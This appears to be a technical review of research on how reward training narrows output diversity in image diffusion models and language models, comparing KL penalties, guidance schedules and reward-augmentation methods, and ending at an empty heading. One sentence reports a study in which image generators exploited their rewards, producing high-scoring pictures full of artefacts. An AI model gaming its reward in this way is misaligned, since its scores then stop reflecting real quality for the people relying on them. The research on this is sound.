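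With a penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution instead. Training that stops early is harder to analyse, because the lemma describes only the end point. Liu, Huang and colleagues model the path with an equation from evolutionary biology. If mode k has share w_k and average reward r_k, and r̄ is the average reward over all pictures, then

dw_k/dt = w_k(r_k − r̄)

Modes that score above average grow and the rest shrink. The solution is w_k(t) ∝ w_k(0) · exp(t · r_k), which is the tilted distribution over modes with training time t in place of λ. In this model, stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty, so the first section's table of answers A, B and C would apply here too. A real network will behave differently, since an update that favours one mode also changes the others.

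In actual training runs, models remain far from producing only one picture per prompt. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GRPO and no penalty roughly halved the average distance between pictures generated from the same prompt.

### Penalties that act on every step

The KL divergence between two diffusion models has no simple formula, so Jena and colleagues penalise an upper bound, the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions, added up over the steps:

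β · Σ_t ‖ε_trained(x_t) − ε_ref(x_t)‖²

The developer must choose β before training, and testing each value took 32 GPU-hours. A value that works well for one generator may be useless for another. Stable Diffusion XL produced high-quality pictures at β = 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down there and did best at 0.1, although the two have similar architectures. *GARDO* adds that a penalty can slow learning when the reference model is weak.

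LoRA scaling is an alternative that takes less compute. After training, the developer multiplies the LoRA weights by a number between 0 and 1, which gives a generator partway between the reference model and the trained one. Jena and colleagues show that, near the optimum, this is equivalent to a penalty on distance from the original weights. They call it an ordinary squared-distance penalty, but the penalty in their proof weights each direction by the curvature of the objective, so it penalizes changes more heavily in directions that strongly affect the reward.

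Both methods penalise every sampling step, including the late ones, which mostly set details and style. Training on preference scores tends to change those features, so penalising the late steps gives up reward and protects few modes. Liu, Huang and colleagues generated pictures that shared their first denoising steps and then diverged, and found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in diversity.

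They also found that Flow-GRPO's optional KL penalty is weakest early in denoising, because it divides by the variance of the added noise, which is largest at the start. In their formulas, the penalty for a given change in the network's output is proportional to (1 − t)/t, where t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0. The same change is therefore penalized 81 times as much at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9.

### Following the reference model first and the trained model later

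Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), the remedy from Jena and colleagues, needs no further training. It runs both models while sampling and mixes their scores (the gradients that guide denoising):

mixed score = γ(t) · s_ref + (1 − γ(t)) · s_trained

γ(t) = 1 − (1 − t)^p

The reference model's weight, γ, falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end, when only the trained model is used. The exponent p sets how long the reference model dominates. Halfway through sampling, γ is 0.5 for p = 1, 0.75 for p = 2 and 0.97 for p = 5. The user can try different values of p on a finished model without retraining.

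The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL with DRaFT on PickScore and on HPSv2, then compared AIG against KL penalties and LoRA scaling over a range of settings. To measure diversity, they generated 50 pictures for each of 40 prompts and compared them with the reference model's pictures. With PickScore, AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and diversity on both generators, by every measure they used. Its lead was smaller with HPSv2. Of the two older methods, LoRA scaling was usually better for PickScore, and KL penalties were better for HPSv2.

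The spectral distance, one of the paper's diversity measures, is new. It compares two sets of images by sorting the eigenvalues of each set's embedding covariance matrix and adding up the squared differences between them. Unlike FID, it responds to a loss of variation but not to a shift in the average. It does not measure which features vary, so a generator that lost all variation in pose but gained an equal amount in colour could get a perfect score.

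In the user study, 36 people cast over 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine pictures from AIG with sets of nine from unpenalised DRaFT, shown side by side. Across the four combinations of generator and reward, AIG won 77% to 87% of the votes on diversity and 32% to 58% on quality, while DRaFT won 16% to 24% on quality. Most votes on fit with the prompt were ties. The study did not include KL penalties or LoRA scaling, so it shows that people notice the restored variety but does not show that AIG's timing is better than a uniform penalty.

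*ImageReFL* (2025) proposes much the same idea, using the reference model for the early steps and the reward-trained model for the later ones. This works only if each of the reference model's modes has a high-scoring version nearby. Jena and colleagues expect this to hold for changes of style, but not always for changes in the number or position of objects, which the early steps have already determined.

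### Preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, study generators that converge on one look even when the prompts ask for different things. They call this preference mode collapse and built a test for it, DivGenBench, with 800 prompts on each of four subjects:

| Subject | What the prompts vary | What the score measures |
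|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and 40 facial features | Average similarity between all pairs of faces (lower is better) |
| Style | 27 styles of painting | Estimated share of a collection of real paintings that the pictures would match, relative to other real paintings |
| Layout | 80 kinds of object, in groups of two to five | How little the objects' positions overlap between pictures of the same prompt |
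| Tone | 18 terms for saturation, contrast and brightness | Spread of those three properties across the pictures |

Only the layout score compares pictures generated from the same prompt. The other three scores combine pictures from different prompts, so they mainly measure whether the generator still follows varied instructions. A generator that drew one fixed picture for each prompt could score well on all three, even though it would have collapsed in the lemma's sense.

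The results for FLUX.1-dev, trained on the preference model HPS-v2.1, include SRPO, another recent training method, and D²-Align, Chen and colleagues' own:

| Method | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 | 0.517 |
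| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 | 0.623 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 | 0.636 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and the lowest diversity on all four subjects, covering only a quarter as much of the painting collection as the untrained generator. Its GenEval score also fell, showing that it matched prompts less well. Twenty people who judged the pictures agreed about tone, and chose Flow-GRPO as the best at reflecting the requested variety 7.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the untrained generator. The identity prompts name six ethnicities, so the shift toward White faces under related preference scores could explain part of the loss of diversity on those prompts.

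D²-Align tries to correct the reward before training on it. HPS-v2.1 compares an embedding of the picture with an embedding of the prompt, and it gives high scores to smooth, glossy pictures even when the prompt asks for something else. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture. They therefore looked for a vector b that would do this job better than any single word. If e is the prompt's embedding, the method forms e₊ from e + b and e₋ from e − b, rescales both to length 1, and scores the picture against

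e₋ + 1.5 · (e₊ − e₋)

The first stage keeps the generator fixed and trains b for 3,000 steps to maximize the corrected scores of the generator's pictures. The second stage keeps b fixed and trains the generator on the corrected reward for 20 steps. Because the first stage picks a reward under which the original generator's pictures already score well, the correction may work partly by pulling the generator back toward the reference model.

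D²-Align also reached a lower reward than DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which trained for 300 steps each. Some of its advantage in diversity may therefore come from gentler training. A fairer comparison would be to stop the two GRPO methods once they reached D²-Align's score of 0.343.

### Adding variety to the reward

DiverseGRPO keeps the reward model and adds a bonus for unusual pictures. It uses DreamSim, an embedding network fitted to human judgements of similarity, to measure the distances between the pictures generated for each prompt, then sorts them into clusters. Each picture in a cluster of n, out of N pictures for that prompt, gets a bonus of √(N/n). With 16 pictures, one alone in its cluster gets 4, and one in a cluster of 15 gets 1.03. The bonus counts toward the reward with a weight of 0.7. DiverseGRPO also penalises divergence from the reference model, but only during the first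 four steps and without dividing by the noise variance.

The bonus is strong enough to override the original proportions. Suppose two modes differ by 0.1 in average score and the clustering separates them perfectly. According to the evolutionary equation, their shares stop changing when score plus bonus is equal for both. The lower-scoring mode then has about 45% of the pictures, even if it began with 5%. But if the clustering always forms several clusters, pictures will also receive bonuses for trivial differences once they look alike.

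With PickScore as the reward, Liu, Huang and colleagues raised the DreamSim diversity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.128 with Flow-GRPO to 0.152 with their own method, while PickScore stayed at 0.88. On FLUX.1-dev, diversity rose from 0.138 to 0.158. They ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty because the penalty slowed learning too much, so these figures do not compare an early penalty with a uniform one.

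DRIFT, from Liu, Li and colleagues, changes GRPO in three ways. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half that lie closest together. It also adds noise to the encoded prompt during training and gives each image a bonus for its average DreamSim distance from the rest of its group.

When researchers drew 16 candidate pictures per prompt and trained on the eight most similar instead of all 16, diversity surprisingly rose from 0.468 to 0.582, and reward rose from 0.536 to 0.730. They argue that outliers with extreme scores would otherwise sharpen the distribution too fast.

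They ran DiverseGRPO and GARDO alongside DRIFT, with PickScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the reward:

| Method | Diversity, SD 1.5 | Recall, SD 1.5 | Reward, SD 1.5 | Diversity, SD 3.5 | Recall, SD 3.5 | Reward, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.748 | 1.000 | 0.265 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.173 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.199 | 0.593 | 0.376 | 0.069 | 0.735 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.295 | 0.550 | 0.401 | 0.083 | 0.741 |
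| GARDO | 0.457 | 0.267 | 0.618 | 0.444 | 0.139 | 0.854 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 0.274 | 0.653 | 0.440 | 0.127 | 0.859 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.297 | 0.919 | 0.469 | 0.172 | 0.913 |

Diversity here is the average squared DreamSim distance between images generated from the same prompt, and recall is the share of the untrained generator's images that the trained one still covers. DRIFT scores best among the trained models in every column but still loses about a quarter of the original diversity and most of the recall.

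Plain GRPO optimizes only reward, so at its optimum it would score at least as high as DRIFT. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored far lower. Either training stopped too early or the model settled on a mode with mediocre reward and no longer explored, so the table doesn't compare fully trained models.

DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances, so recall is a more independent test of its diversity. On a larger set of 100 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT scored 0.627 on DreamSim diversity and DiverseGRPO scored 0.513, but both had a recall of 0.339. Much of DRIFT's extra variety may therefore be new rather than recovered from the reference model. DRIFT still had the higher reward, at 0.939 against 0.855.

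Liu, Li and colleagues also present a theorem stating that their diversity bonus leaves the optimal generator unchanged. The classical result they adapt requires the bonus to be zero at the end of each run, but theirs depends on the finished picture, so it can change the optimum. It would have to do so to prevent the collapse that the lemma describes.

### The objective or the reward model

Clark and colleagues attribute mode collapse to deficiencies in the reward. Jena and colleagues argue instead that maximising any reward causes it, even if the reward is good. Chen and colleagues also blame the reward model, specifically its built-in biases.

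The lemma predicts one picture per prompt, but it doesn't explain why different prompts should produce the same face or glossy finish. That requires a reward that favours the same features whatever the prompt, as Chen and colleagues propose.

They do conflict over the loss of variety within one prompt, and which is right depends on whether the best pictures tie. Suppose many different pictures of a cat are equally good and a perfect reward model gives them all the same score. The lemma then allows any mixture of them, and under a KL penalty they keep their original proportions. Only false differences in score would narrow the output, so Chen and colleagues would be right. But if people slightly prefer one picture to all the rest, even a perfect reward model would score it higher, and training without the penalty would end with the generator producing only that picture.

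The experiments so far implicate both the reward and the training objective. Changing only the reward can increase variety. When Chen and colleagues added a CLIP score to Flow-GRPO's reward, the similarity between faces fell from 0.391 to 0.276 and style coverage tripled. In their most direct test of the cause, they replaced DanceGRPO's reward with the corrected one and left the rest of its training unchanged. Layout variety rose from 0.488 to 0.604, above the untrained generator's 0.563, and the other three scores improved too. However, the HPS-v2.1 score fell from 0.361 to 0.319, close to the untrained generator's 0.310, so the corrected reward may simply have steered the generator less strongly toward images that HPS-v2.1 scores highly. Changing the objective also helps, since DiverseGRPO and DRIFT preserve more variety even with the biased reward model.

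*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators exploited a wide range of rewards and produced high-scoring pictures full of visual artefacts. This confirms that the scores are flawed, but it doesn't show whether the flaws cause the loss of variety.

A more decisive experiment would train one generator on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, continue both runs well past the usual stopping point, and compare the pictures they generate from the same prompt at equal KL divergence from the reference model. If bias is the main cause, the corrected run should stay varied as training continues, whereas if the objective is the main cause, that run should also narrow, but later and perhaps toward a better picture.

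Another test would use a reward with deliberate ties, such as 1 if the picture contains two cats and 0 if it does not. A KL penalty should then leave the proportions among the successful pictures unchanged. If those pictures still became more alike, the training procedure would be the likely cause. Liu, Li and colleagues already suspect the procedure, because GRPO learns only from pictures the current generator makes, so nothing restores a mode once it stops appearing. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to using the same reward at every denoising step. Applying the two-cats reward only to the late steps could test this.

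## Output diversity of language models before and after RLHF

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers usually train it next on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then on a reward. Either stage could make a chat model keep telling the same joke. Most measurements since 2023 show that finished models give less varied answers to a repeated prompt than earlier versions of the same models. Researchers disagree about which stage is responsible and how many of the lost answers were worth having.

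### The first stage-by-stage measurement

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares three versions of LLaMA 7B, an open language model. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. The second used best-of-16, which samples 16 outputs from the first model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The reward model was trained on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. The third was the first model trained further on the same reward, using PPO, a reinforcement-learning method common in RLHF, with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.05. The supervised model is therefore the reference model, and comparing the other two with it isolates the effect of the reward.

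For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries and scored the set in three ways. The first score counts distinct word sequences and corrects for length. The second is one minus the average similarity between embeddings. The third uses a network that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and it rises when contradictions are more common. To measure diversity across prompts, they took one summary per post and scored those together.

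RLHF greatly lowered per-prompt diversity on the first two measures and left the third about the same. Across prompts the loss was much smaller. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of open models, and these are the scores at the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Per prompt, SFT | Per prompt, RLHF | Across prompts, SFT | Across prompts, RLHF | Across prompts, best-of-64 |
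|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Contradiction | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

An embedding diversity of 0.06 means summaries of the same post had an average pairwise similarity of 0.94, so the 16 summaries drawn for a post differed little from one another.

Kirk and colleagues treat LLaMA's small drop in diversity across prompts as evidence that RLHF pushes a model toward one style whatever the prompt. The OPT results support this less well than the researchers suggest. They write that RLHF models were consistently less diverse across prompts on the embedding measure. This is true of the four smaller OPT models, but at 6.7 billion parameters the scores are equal.

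Best-of-16 did not reduce LLaMA's across-prompt diversity on the first two measures, and the paper infers that the reward model alone cannot explain the drop. This inference is a little hasty, because best-of-16 moves at most 1.84 nats from the supervised model, while PPO can go much further. Optimizing the same reward harder might also have reduced diversity.

Summarization is also an odd test of diversity, because sixteen good summaries of one post should be similar, and some of the differences lost after RLHF may have been mistakes. For general instructions, where variety matters more, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the models. They suspect their measures may be at fault, because these suit short texts and RLHF models tend to write longer answers.

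### Supervised fine-tuning narrows answers too

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used the same diversity measures on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They added Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They also trained some models on news summaries written by a larger "teacher" model. A language model then judged how often each model's summaries beat the human ones:

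| Training | Embedding diversity | Win rate, Reddit posts | Win rate, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 0.46 | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| The same, then DPO | 0.24 | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| The same, then PPO | 0.21 | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's news summaries | 0.07 | 95.7% | 83.4% |

DPO halved diversity and greatly raised the win rate. PPO reduced diversity slightly more than DPO did and made the Reddit summaries worse, even though it was trained for that task.

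The model with the lowest diversity in the table is a student trained without a reward. Its teacher often repeated certain phrases, and about 10% of the student's summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human summaries. The judge scored the student very highly because each summary was fluent and the repetition is noticeable only across several summaries.

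Karouzos and colleagues suggest that PPO and similar methods protect diversity because the model learns from its own outputs. The results with the teacher's data fit this, since PPO scored 0.22 for diversity and DPO scored less than 0.1. But PPO scored below DPO with the Reddit data, and every method scored near 0.30 in another setting, so the ranking of methods depends heavily on the data.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of supervised fine-tuning alone. They trained six models on Alpaca, a common dataset of instructions and answers, and used Self-BLEU, which measures overlapping words and phrases between answers to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. On short prompts, overlap rose from 12.2 to 44.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also rose for all the other models, including three with no previous tuning.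 Quality, as judged by a language model, rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5.

The most detailed breakdown comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and expressed each stage's change in embedding diversity as a percentage of the base model's:

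| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two teacher models, while the Instruct models used more varied sources. The Instruct models' supervised stage started from the less diverse Think model and typically recovered 40% of the lost diversity, so further training can increase diversity as well as reduce it.

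RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model and loses little diversity. Its rewards mostly concern things like correct mathematics and working code, and a reward that only marks answers right or wrong gives many answers the same score, so this result does not show that RLHF is harmless. RL-Zero also gained little in areas its rewards did not cover. Its stories stayed about as varied as the base model's, and a judge preferred them only half the time. The Think and Instruct stories won over 97% of their comparisons with the base model's, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

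Different measures of diversity can give opposite results for these stories. For the Think model, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, because the model phrased much the same story in many more ways. Turning off the step-by-step reasoning that the Think models do before they answer lowered accuracy but did not restore diversity on most tasks.

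Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers, which helps explain these results. With enough examples, the best possible model would give each kind of answer as often as the examples do. Thousands of Reddit users write more kinds of summary than one teacher does, so training on their summaries should produce a more diverse model. Klypa and Cherednichenko add that a model can become narrower than its examples by neglecting their rarer patterns or by forgetting answers it learned in its original training.

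Larger models don't seem to be protected from losing diversity. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base and tuned models from two families on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The tuned models' stories were substantially less varied, and the gap was mostly wider at larger sizes.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that a given increase in a model's uncertainty about the next word goes with nearly three times as large an increase in the variety of meaning after fine-tuning as before it. Although this result points away from diversity loss, it describes how fast variety rises with uncertainty, not how much variety there is, so a fine-tuned model with little uncertainty left can still give similar answers.

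### What the reward objective asks for

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the collapse follows from the training objective. When the KL penalty is weak, the tilted distribution, which is the target of training, is itself concentrated. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another answer that was equally likely under the original model.

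The β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used sounds much gentler, but it has to be read against the scale of their reward. Reward models like theirs learn to make the gap between two scores equal to the log-odds that a rater prefers the first output. If raters prefer summary a to summary b 60% of the time, the gap is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

and with λ = 1/0.05 = 20 the tilt multiplies the odds in favour of a by

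exp(20 × 0.405) = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

Two summaries that the supervised model finds equally likely would end up with probabilities of 99.97% and 0.03%, although four raters in ten preferred the second. At β = 1, the probabilities would be 60% and 40%. Improving the reward model would not help, since the example already assumes an accurate one. Separately, raters may prefer familiar-sounding text, which would bias the scores toward typical answers and narrow the output further.

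GX-Chen and colleagues also tested equal rewards, which should leave the reference model's proportions unchanged. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

This is close to the tied-reward test that could separate the effect of the objective from that of the training procedure, and both seem to have reduced diversity. The optimum would have kept the base model's mix of 1s and 2s. Unless the base model gave 1 nearly every time, training narrowed the output more than the objective required, and any run that settled on 2 went against the optimum. Chance probably played a part, as it does when the copied pictures in Feynman–Kac steering drift toward a single ancestor.

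*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and calls the usual explanation of too little exploration or too weak a penalty incomplete. It proposes scaling each reward by the inverse of the outcome's probability. In the evolutionary equation from the previous section, dividing each reward by the outcome's current share would stop the growth of common answers early, and the shares would settle in proportion to the rewards. Answers A, B and C, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, would get 42%, 38% and 21%. This preserves plenty of variety, perhaps too much if C is a bad answer.

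### Why nonzero probability is too weak a guarantee

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* supports the opposing view, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, with an identity:

−KL(p ‖ p_ref) = H(p) + Σ p(x) · log p_ref(x)

H(p) is the entropy of the outputs, so the penalty rewards varied output and output to which the reference model assigns high probability. Both terms counteract collapse if the reference model's outputs are varied.

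Every output therefore keeps some probability, but that probability can be arbitrarily small. With the reward gap of 0.1 and β of 0.001 used above, the lower-reward answer has a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

For an answer to keep at least half its original odds against a higher-reward one, β must be at least the reward gap divided by ln 2. In the 60–40 example, this minimum is 0.58, over ten times the value that Kirk and colleagues used.

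Kirk and colleagues tried penalty weights (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that stronger penalties gave *less* per-prompt diversity and generally worse summaries. The tilted distribution cannot explain this. Training started from the supervised model, so leaving it unchanged would have preserved more diversity and incurred no penalty. The runs at higher weights must therefore have ended well short of the optimum. The experiment is good evidence that raising β can fail in practice, but it provides little evidence about what a well-optimised penalty would do.

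Another idea is to reverse the direction of the penalty. KL divergence is not symmetric, and many researchers expect KL(p_ref ‖ p), the "forward" version, to keep more modes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

p(x) = β · p_ref(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, which makes the probabilities add up to one. They conclude that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction. For the main answer this looks right. With β = 0.02, the forward penalty gives A about 94% of the probability, and the usual penalty gives it 99.7%. For rare answers the direction matters a good deal more than their summary suggests. B gets 5.3% with the forward penalty where it would otherwise get 0.3%, and C gets 0.4% where it would otherwise get about 2 in a trillion.

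### Counting only the good answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a diversity score should count only outputs above a quality bar, because random letters would otherwise score as highly diverse despite being useless. On this measure, which they call effective semantic diversity, preference-tuned models score higher than models without preference tuning.

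Their main test uses computer programs, which can be compared without using another language model as a judge. They rewrote 108 competition problems as open-ended requests. Each request describes an input format, such as a list of four-number tuples, and asks for a function that processes the input in any way. Every model wrote 32 programs per request. A program counted as valid if it ran on all the test inputs without an error and always returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test, even if their code differed.

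They compared base, supervised and preference-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, and reported differences in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.8 is usually considered large:

| Comparison, programs | Difference |
|---|---|
| Base to preference-tuned, effective diversity | +1.29 |
| SFT to reinforcement learning, effective diversity | +2.49 |
| Base to preference-tuned, embedding diversity | −2.29 |
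| SFT to reinforcement learning, distinctness among valid programs only | −3.12 |

The same programs can support opposite conclusions, depending on how diversity is measured. Preference tuning greatly reduces diversity on the embedding measure that earlier studies relied on, but increases it when only valid programs count. The last row shows that reinforcement learning produced more duplicates among the valid programs, but it produced so many more valid programs that the number of distinct ones still rose.

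The finding also held for 100 creative writing prompts, where effective diversity rose by 1.53 standard deviations from base to preference-tuned models. This evidence is weaker because one language model judged both the quality of the stories and their similarity.

As printed, the scoring formula for programs counts a valid program and an invalid one as a distinct pair. This raises the scores of models with many failures, so the tuned models' true advantage may be larger than the table shows. However, standard deviations don't show how many more distinct programs a user should expect. The test for a valid program is also very lenient, since a function that ignores its purpose and returns the first number in the list would pass.

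### How both results can hold

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with a supervised model that already wrote usable summaries, so RLHF had few failures to remove and the loss of diversity was the larger effect. Shypula and colleagues included base models that often failed to write a working program. For those models, the increase in good answers outweighed the duplication.

The number of draws matters too. Suppose that 20% of a base model's answers are good, spread evenly over 50 kinds, while 90% of a tuned model's answers are good, spread evenly over 15 kinds. The expected number of distinct good kinds after K draws is

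N · [1 − (1 − v/N)^K]

where N is the number of kinds and v is the share of good answers.

| Draws | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| 1,000 | 49.1 | 15.0 |

The tuned model is better for up to about 90 requests, and the base model is better beyond that. The tuned model therefore suits a user who wants a few story ideas, while the base model suits a laboratory that generates training data or a society in which millions of people ask the same question. Real models' outputs won't divide so neatly into kinds, but there are signs of the same reversal. In the Olmo study, Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models solved more reasoning problems than models trained on correctness rewards when both had many attempts. Shypula and colleagues call for tests with more than 32 samples.

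The Olmo study also estimates how much of the lost diversity came from discarding wrong answers, by measuring diversity over all answers and then over only the correct ones. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, 38% of the drop remained among correct answers, so most of the loss came from discarding errors. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about format, 83% remained, so discarding errors explains little of the loss. Stories and contested questions can't be analyzed this way unless someone decides which answers count as good. On one set of contested questions, diversity fell by 78% in the Think models.

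### MARA: paying extra for rare good answers

If equal rewards keep a rare answer rare, a higher reward can make it common. GX-Chen and colleagues work out the exact amount and call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It changes only the rewards, in four steps:

1. Draw a batch of answers from the current model and score them.
2. Set a threshold τ for a good answer. Where no natural threshold exists, use a high percentile of the batch's scores.
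3. Among the good answers, choose as the anchor z the one that the reference model finds most likely.
4. Leave the rewards of the other answers alone, and replace the reward of every good answer y with

r(z) + β · [log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(y)]

Training then continues as usual on the new rewards. The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference among good answers, because substituting it into the tilt gives p_ref(y) · exp(r_new(y)/β) = p_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good answer.

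With β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, consider answers A, B and C, which score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. A is the anchor and keeps its reward, while B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 · ln 2, or 1.069. A and B then each get almost exactly half the probability, and C gets about 0.06%. If C had scored 1.0, its reward would rise to 1.18, and each answer would get a third. The result depends on the threshold, since C gains nothing while it scores 0.5, however many people would have liked it.

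In the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still earned nearly full reward. For open-ended chat the effect is less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts and tested it on prompts that invite varied answers. RLOO is another reinforcement-learning method, on which they built MARA:

| Method | Score from a separate reward model | Distinct word sequences | Embedding diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
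|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with the forward penalty has the best quality score and produces the most kinds of answers. Each count of kinds has a standard error of about 0.25, so its lead over GRPO in that count is only suggestive. Embedding diversity did not improve. GRPO had barely reduced the number of kinds, so this is a weak test of whether MARA remedies collapse.

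I think the mixed scores have a simple explanation in the formula: MARA evens out individual texts, whereas users care about kinds of answer.

A joke that can be worded in a thousand ways gets a thousand times as many shares as a joke with only one wording. Long answers may also benefit, because each extra word lowers an answer's probability under the reference model and so raises its bonus. At β = 0.001, 100 extra words, each with a probability of one in ten, would add about 0.23 to the bonus.

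A drug design test fits this reading. At the lower of two quality thresholds, MARA found 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules on one task, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. The number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59, with wide error margins.

### Changing the training examples or the loss

Diverse Preference Optimization, which GX-Chen and colleagues cite as a way of selecting diverse data, changes which pairs of answers the model learns from, but not the reward. In each pair, the preferred answer is a rare one among those that score well, and the rejected answer is a common one among those that score badly, so the model never learns to avoid an answer merely because it is rare.

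This kind of pressure can produce varied but poor stories. In the tests in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a related method, Diversified DPO, gave Llama-3.1-8B the highest embedding diversity of any method, but average quality was only 0.534, and just 1.7% of the stories counted as complete. A rival method, Diversity Quality Optimization, reached a quality of 0.983. These results come from reruns by researchers promoting their own method, so the original developers might have got better results.

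That method, DIVLM, first broadens the model with continued pre-training and then uses reinforcement learning to recover quality. The ordinary tuned Llama model had 42.1% of the semantic variation found in human stories, and DIVLM raised this to 76.2%. For Gemma, another open model, DIVLM raised it from 41.8% to 60.4%. Quality stayed close to that of the ordinary tuned models. A model can evidently keep a fair amount of variety through reinforcement learning if it has enough beforehand.

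*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy subject to a minimum level of quality. The version with a KL term matched or beat RLHF on Qwen models but did slightly worse on Llama models, which were more diverse to start with.

For the supervised stage, Klypa and Cherednichenko propose a new loss, TOFU, with two parts. The first trains a sharpened copy of the model's predictions to match the examples, and leaves the model itself flatter. If sharpening squares the probabilities and rescales them, predictions of 75% and 25% become 90% and 10%, so the model can fit examples with a 90–10 split while its own predictions stay at 75–25. The second part gives more weight to words that the model still predicts badly. With p as the probability of the correct word, the weight is

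(1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · log p

At γ = 2, a word with a probability of 0.2 gets about 40 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.9, which keeps common patterns from drowning out rare ones.

On short prompts, TOFU cut the overlap between Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 44.5 with the standard loss to 20.9, while quality fell slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0. The base model's overlap was 12.2. On school mathematics problems, the share that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at least once in several attempts rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the share of attempts that were correct fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko do not establish whether the extra variety survives a later stage of reward training.

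### Mixing the tuned model with its reference model

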